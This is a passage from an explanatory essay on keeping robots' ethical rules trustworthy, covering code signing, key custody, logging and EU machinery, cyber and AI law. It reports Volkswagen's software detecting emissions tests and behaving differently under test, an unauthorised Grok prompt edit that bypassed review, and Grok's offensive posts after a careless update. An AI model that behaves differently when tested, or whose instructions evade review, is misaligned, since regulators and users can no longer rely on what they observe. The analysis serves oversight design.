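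People disagree about what such evidence is for. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues follow aviation, where investigators of major accidents collect information only to improve safety, so that staff can speak without fear of punishment. Ashby wants an audit trail that shows who is liable. In his example, a driverless car crosses into India and hits a cow to avoid a dog. The manufacturer might be liable if the car had failed to load the Indian traffic rules, but not if the rules it loaded gave cows too low a priority. Both uses are reasonable, but an engineer who expects a prosecution may be less willing to explain what went wrong.

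A box that stores images and sound from someone's home is also a privacy risk, and Charisi and colleagues leave open how to protect that data. Encrypting the data would help, but if only the manufacturer had the key, Rose's family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what happened.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency in autonomous systems for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A buyer can use it to specify how much a robot must record. A robot could reach a high level and still have bad rules, although their effects would be easier to trace.

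### What a signature proves

A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is any good. In the toy RSA example, a file with the hash 2 had the signature 18. Suppose that file is the helpful shell-game program, and the aggressive one has the hash 3. The manufacturer can sign the aggressive program too:

3^27 mod 55 = 42

The robot checks this by computing 42^3 mod 55 = 3, which matches the hash, and runs the program.

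Volkswagen's emissions software was approved in this sense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, from January 2017, describes how engineers could not make a diesel engine that was both clean enough and attractive enough for American buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the tests. The software recognised the published driving patterns used in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Prosecutors alleged that a head of engine development had authorised the project.

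A check for unauthorised changes would have found nothing wrong with these cars. In 2014 the conspirators improved the deception through an official update, which a secure update system would also have delivered to every car. The update used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test, but the conspirators told regulators and customers that it would make the cars more durable and deal with emissions problems.

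Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road and comparing them with the laboratory results. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed it on innocent technical faults. As part of its settlement, the company agreed to test its vehicles in use with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used. For a robot with ethical rules, the equivalent would be an outside body that observes its behaviour at work, using equipment the manufacturer does not control. Volkswagen also destroyed documents and pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. This is a good reason not to leave a manufacturer with the only copy of a robot's logs.

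An insider can also change a system without approval. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am on 14 May. The change got around xAI's review process and directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not identify the person or explain how the change got through. Newsday (2025) adds that in February xAI had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

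Grok is a chatbot, but its prompt serves the same purpose as a robot's constitution, and adding a few words to it changed Grok's behaviour as quickly as the minus sign changed Walter's. A signature could have stopped this kind of edit if the system refused unsigned prompts and no one could sign a prompt alone. Suppose a company requires signatures from any two of three people, and each has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest or losing a key. The chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single signer. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it would not have applied to Volkswagen, where managers and engineers cooperated in the deception.

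In July 2025 Grok posted praise for Hitler because of a change xAI itself had made. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to lines including one that told Grok to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points to another line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI had added it to its published instructions a few days earlier. Publishing the instructions made the line easy to find afterwards but did not prevent the harm. A robot that accepted only signed instructions would also have accepted these if its manufacturer had signed the update.

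### Who should hold the keys?

Manufacturers usually sign their own software, and they are well placed to do so because they understand it and can repair every robot at once. But they may also have a reason to approve something harmful, as Volkswagen did, and they may stop issuing repairs. Ashby cites Android phones, 87% of which were insecure in 2015, and blames Google's decision to leave updates to phone manufacturers. A robot that accepts only its manufacturer's signature could become impossible to repair if that company closed.

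Owners could hold the keys instead. The hospital with the faulty mealtime rule could then correct it the same day, without waiting for the manufacturer. However, the owner of a robot is not always the person it looks after. A relative who bought the reminder robot could approve a rule that accepts every refusal of insulin, and the robot would treat it as legitimate. Many owners would also store their keys insecurely.

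Ashby proposes giving official bodies the keys for the ethical rules, which would make liability clearer. He doubts that existing government bodies could write all the rules in time, so he suggests that an independent non-profit could set standards, starting with the most urgent ones.

He anticipates the objection that central ethics authorities sound like part of a dictatorship. He replies that behaving ethically is mostly a matter of obeying laws, which every stable society needs, and that the authorities could be independent of the legislature. This only partly answers the objection. Officials and citizens sometimes refuse to carry out an unjust law, which limits what a bad government can do. If robots had to load the government's module before they could work, one signed file could leave all of them unable to refuse overnight.

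Ashby's own example, the Boeing 737 MAX, also counts against relying on one public body. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down. Ashby criticises the US Federal Aviation Administration for delegating regulatory authority to Boeing employees and for leaving the aircraft in service after the first crash. He asks who regulates the regulators. An authority that issued ethics modules could come under the same pressure from industry.

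A better arrangement would divide control. The manufacturer could sign the software, a public body could sign a short list of prohibitions, and the hospital could sign local rules within published limits. The robot would need all three signatures, so no single dishonest insider could change everything. This could delay an urgent correction, since several organisations might have to agree to it. The hospital could keep the power to withdraw, on its own, a dangerous local rule, provided the robot then returned to a safe earlier version instead of stopping.

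Dividing the keys makes secret changes harder but doesn't help the signers decide which rules to approve. They could all still miss the gap in the mealtime rule.

### What the law requires

Manufacturers must comply with new European rules for machinery, which includes many robots, from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires protection against corruption. It covers accidental and intentional changes to software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

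That last duty is useful because it covers insiders. A robot that complied would keep a trace of both an unauthorised edit, like the one at xAI, and an official update, like Volkswagen's in 2014. The trace would show that the software had changed, but investigators would still have to work out what the change was for.

It is less clear how much of an ethical layer the duty covers. A rule that stops a robot from crushing someone is plainly critical to safety, but one about whether to keep a patient's door closed for privacy may not be. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the privacy rule needs no such protection.

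The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, is broader. It requires manufacturers to protect programs, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, although a robot may work for much longer. The law excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, so whether it covers a care robot depends partly on whether the manufacturer sells it as a medical device.

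The reference to the user also affects the argument about keys. If a hospital changes its own robot's ethical rules, the change counts as authorised under this part of the Act, even if the manufacturer thinks it unwise.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the quality of a robot's decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs and protect the system against attempts to alter its behaviour. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will go into the Machinery Regulation instead. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*,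 the European Commission can add them through secondary legislation. How much of the duty to manage risks to fundamental rights will apply to robots therefore depends on what the Commission adds.

Standards give engineers more detailed instructions. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, including cybersecurity where it affects safety, but not care robots in people's homes. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues describe an older standard that does cover them, ISO 13482:2014. It addresses safety hazards, including a robot making a wrong decision, but not wider ethical harms.

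BS 8611, the British guide to ethical design, addresses those harms. Its 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, loss of trust and invasion of privacy. Designers assess how each might arise in their robot, reduce the risk, and check that the remedy works. An assessor using the guide could ask whether an assistant that understands the shell game might deceive the person it helps. But the guide is voluntary, and it doesn't set a standard that a robot's rules must meet or provide a way to find contradictions among them.

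| Text | Force | Integrity | Adequacy of ethical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Law from 20 January 2027 | Required for software and data critical to safety | Covered only where a bad rule creates a safety hazard |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, mostly from 11 December 2027 | Required | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but not directly for machinery | Required | Partly covered, through risks to fundamental rights |
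| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary standard | Covered where cybersecurity affects safety | Not covered |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary guidance | Not the main subject | Covered by an assessment of ethical risks |

Safety law clearly covers only some of the mistakes the reminder robot could make. If the robot accepts a patient's refusal of insulin she urgently needs, it endangers her health, which safety law can address. If it keeps pressing a competent woman to take a vitamin pill she has decided against, it injures nobody. The Machinery Regulation does tell designers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine, which might cover constant nagging. But only the voluntary guidance would clearly lead the robot's maker to ask whether it ought to respect her decision.
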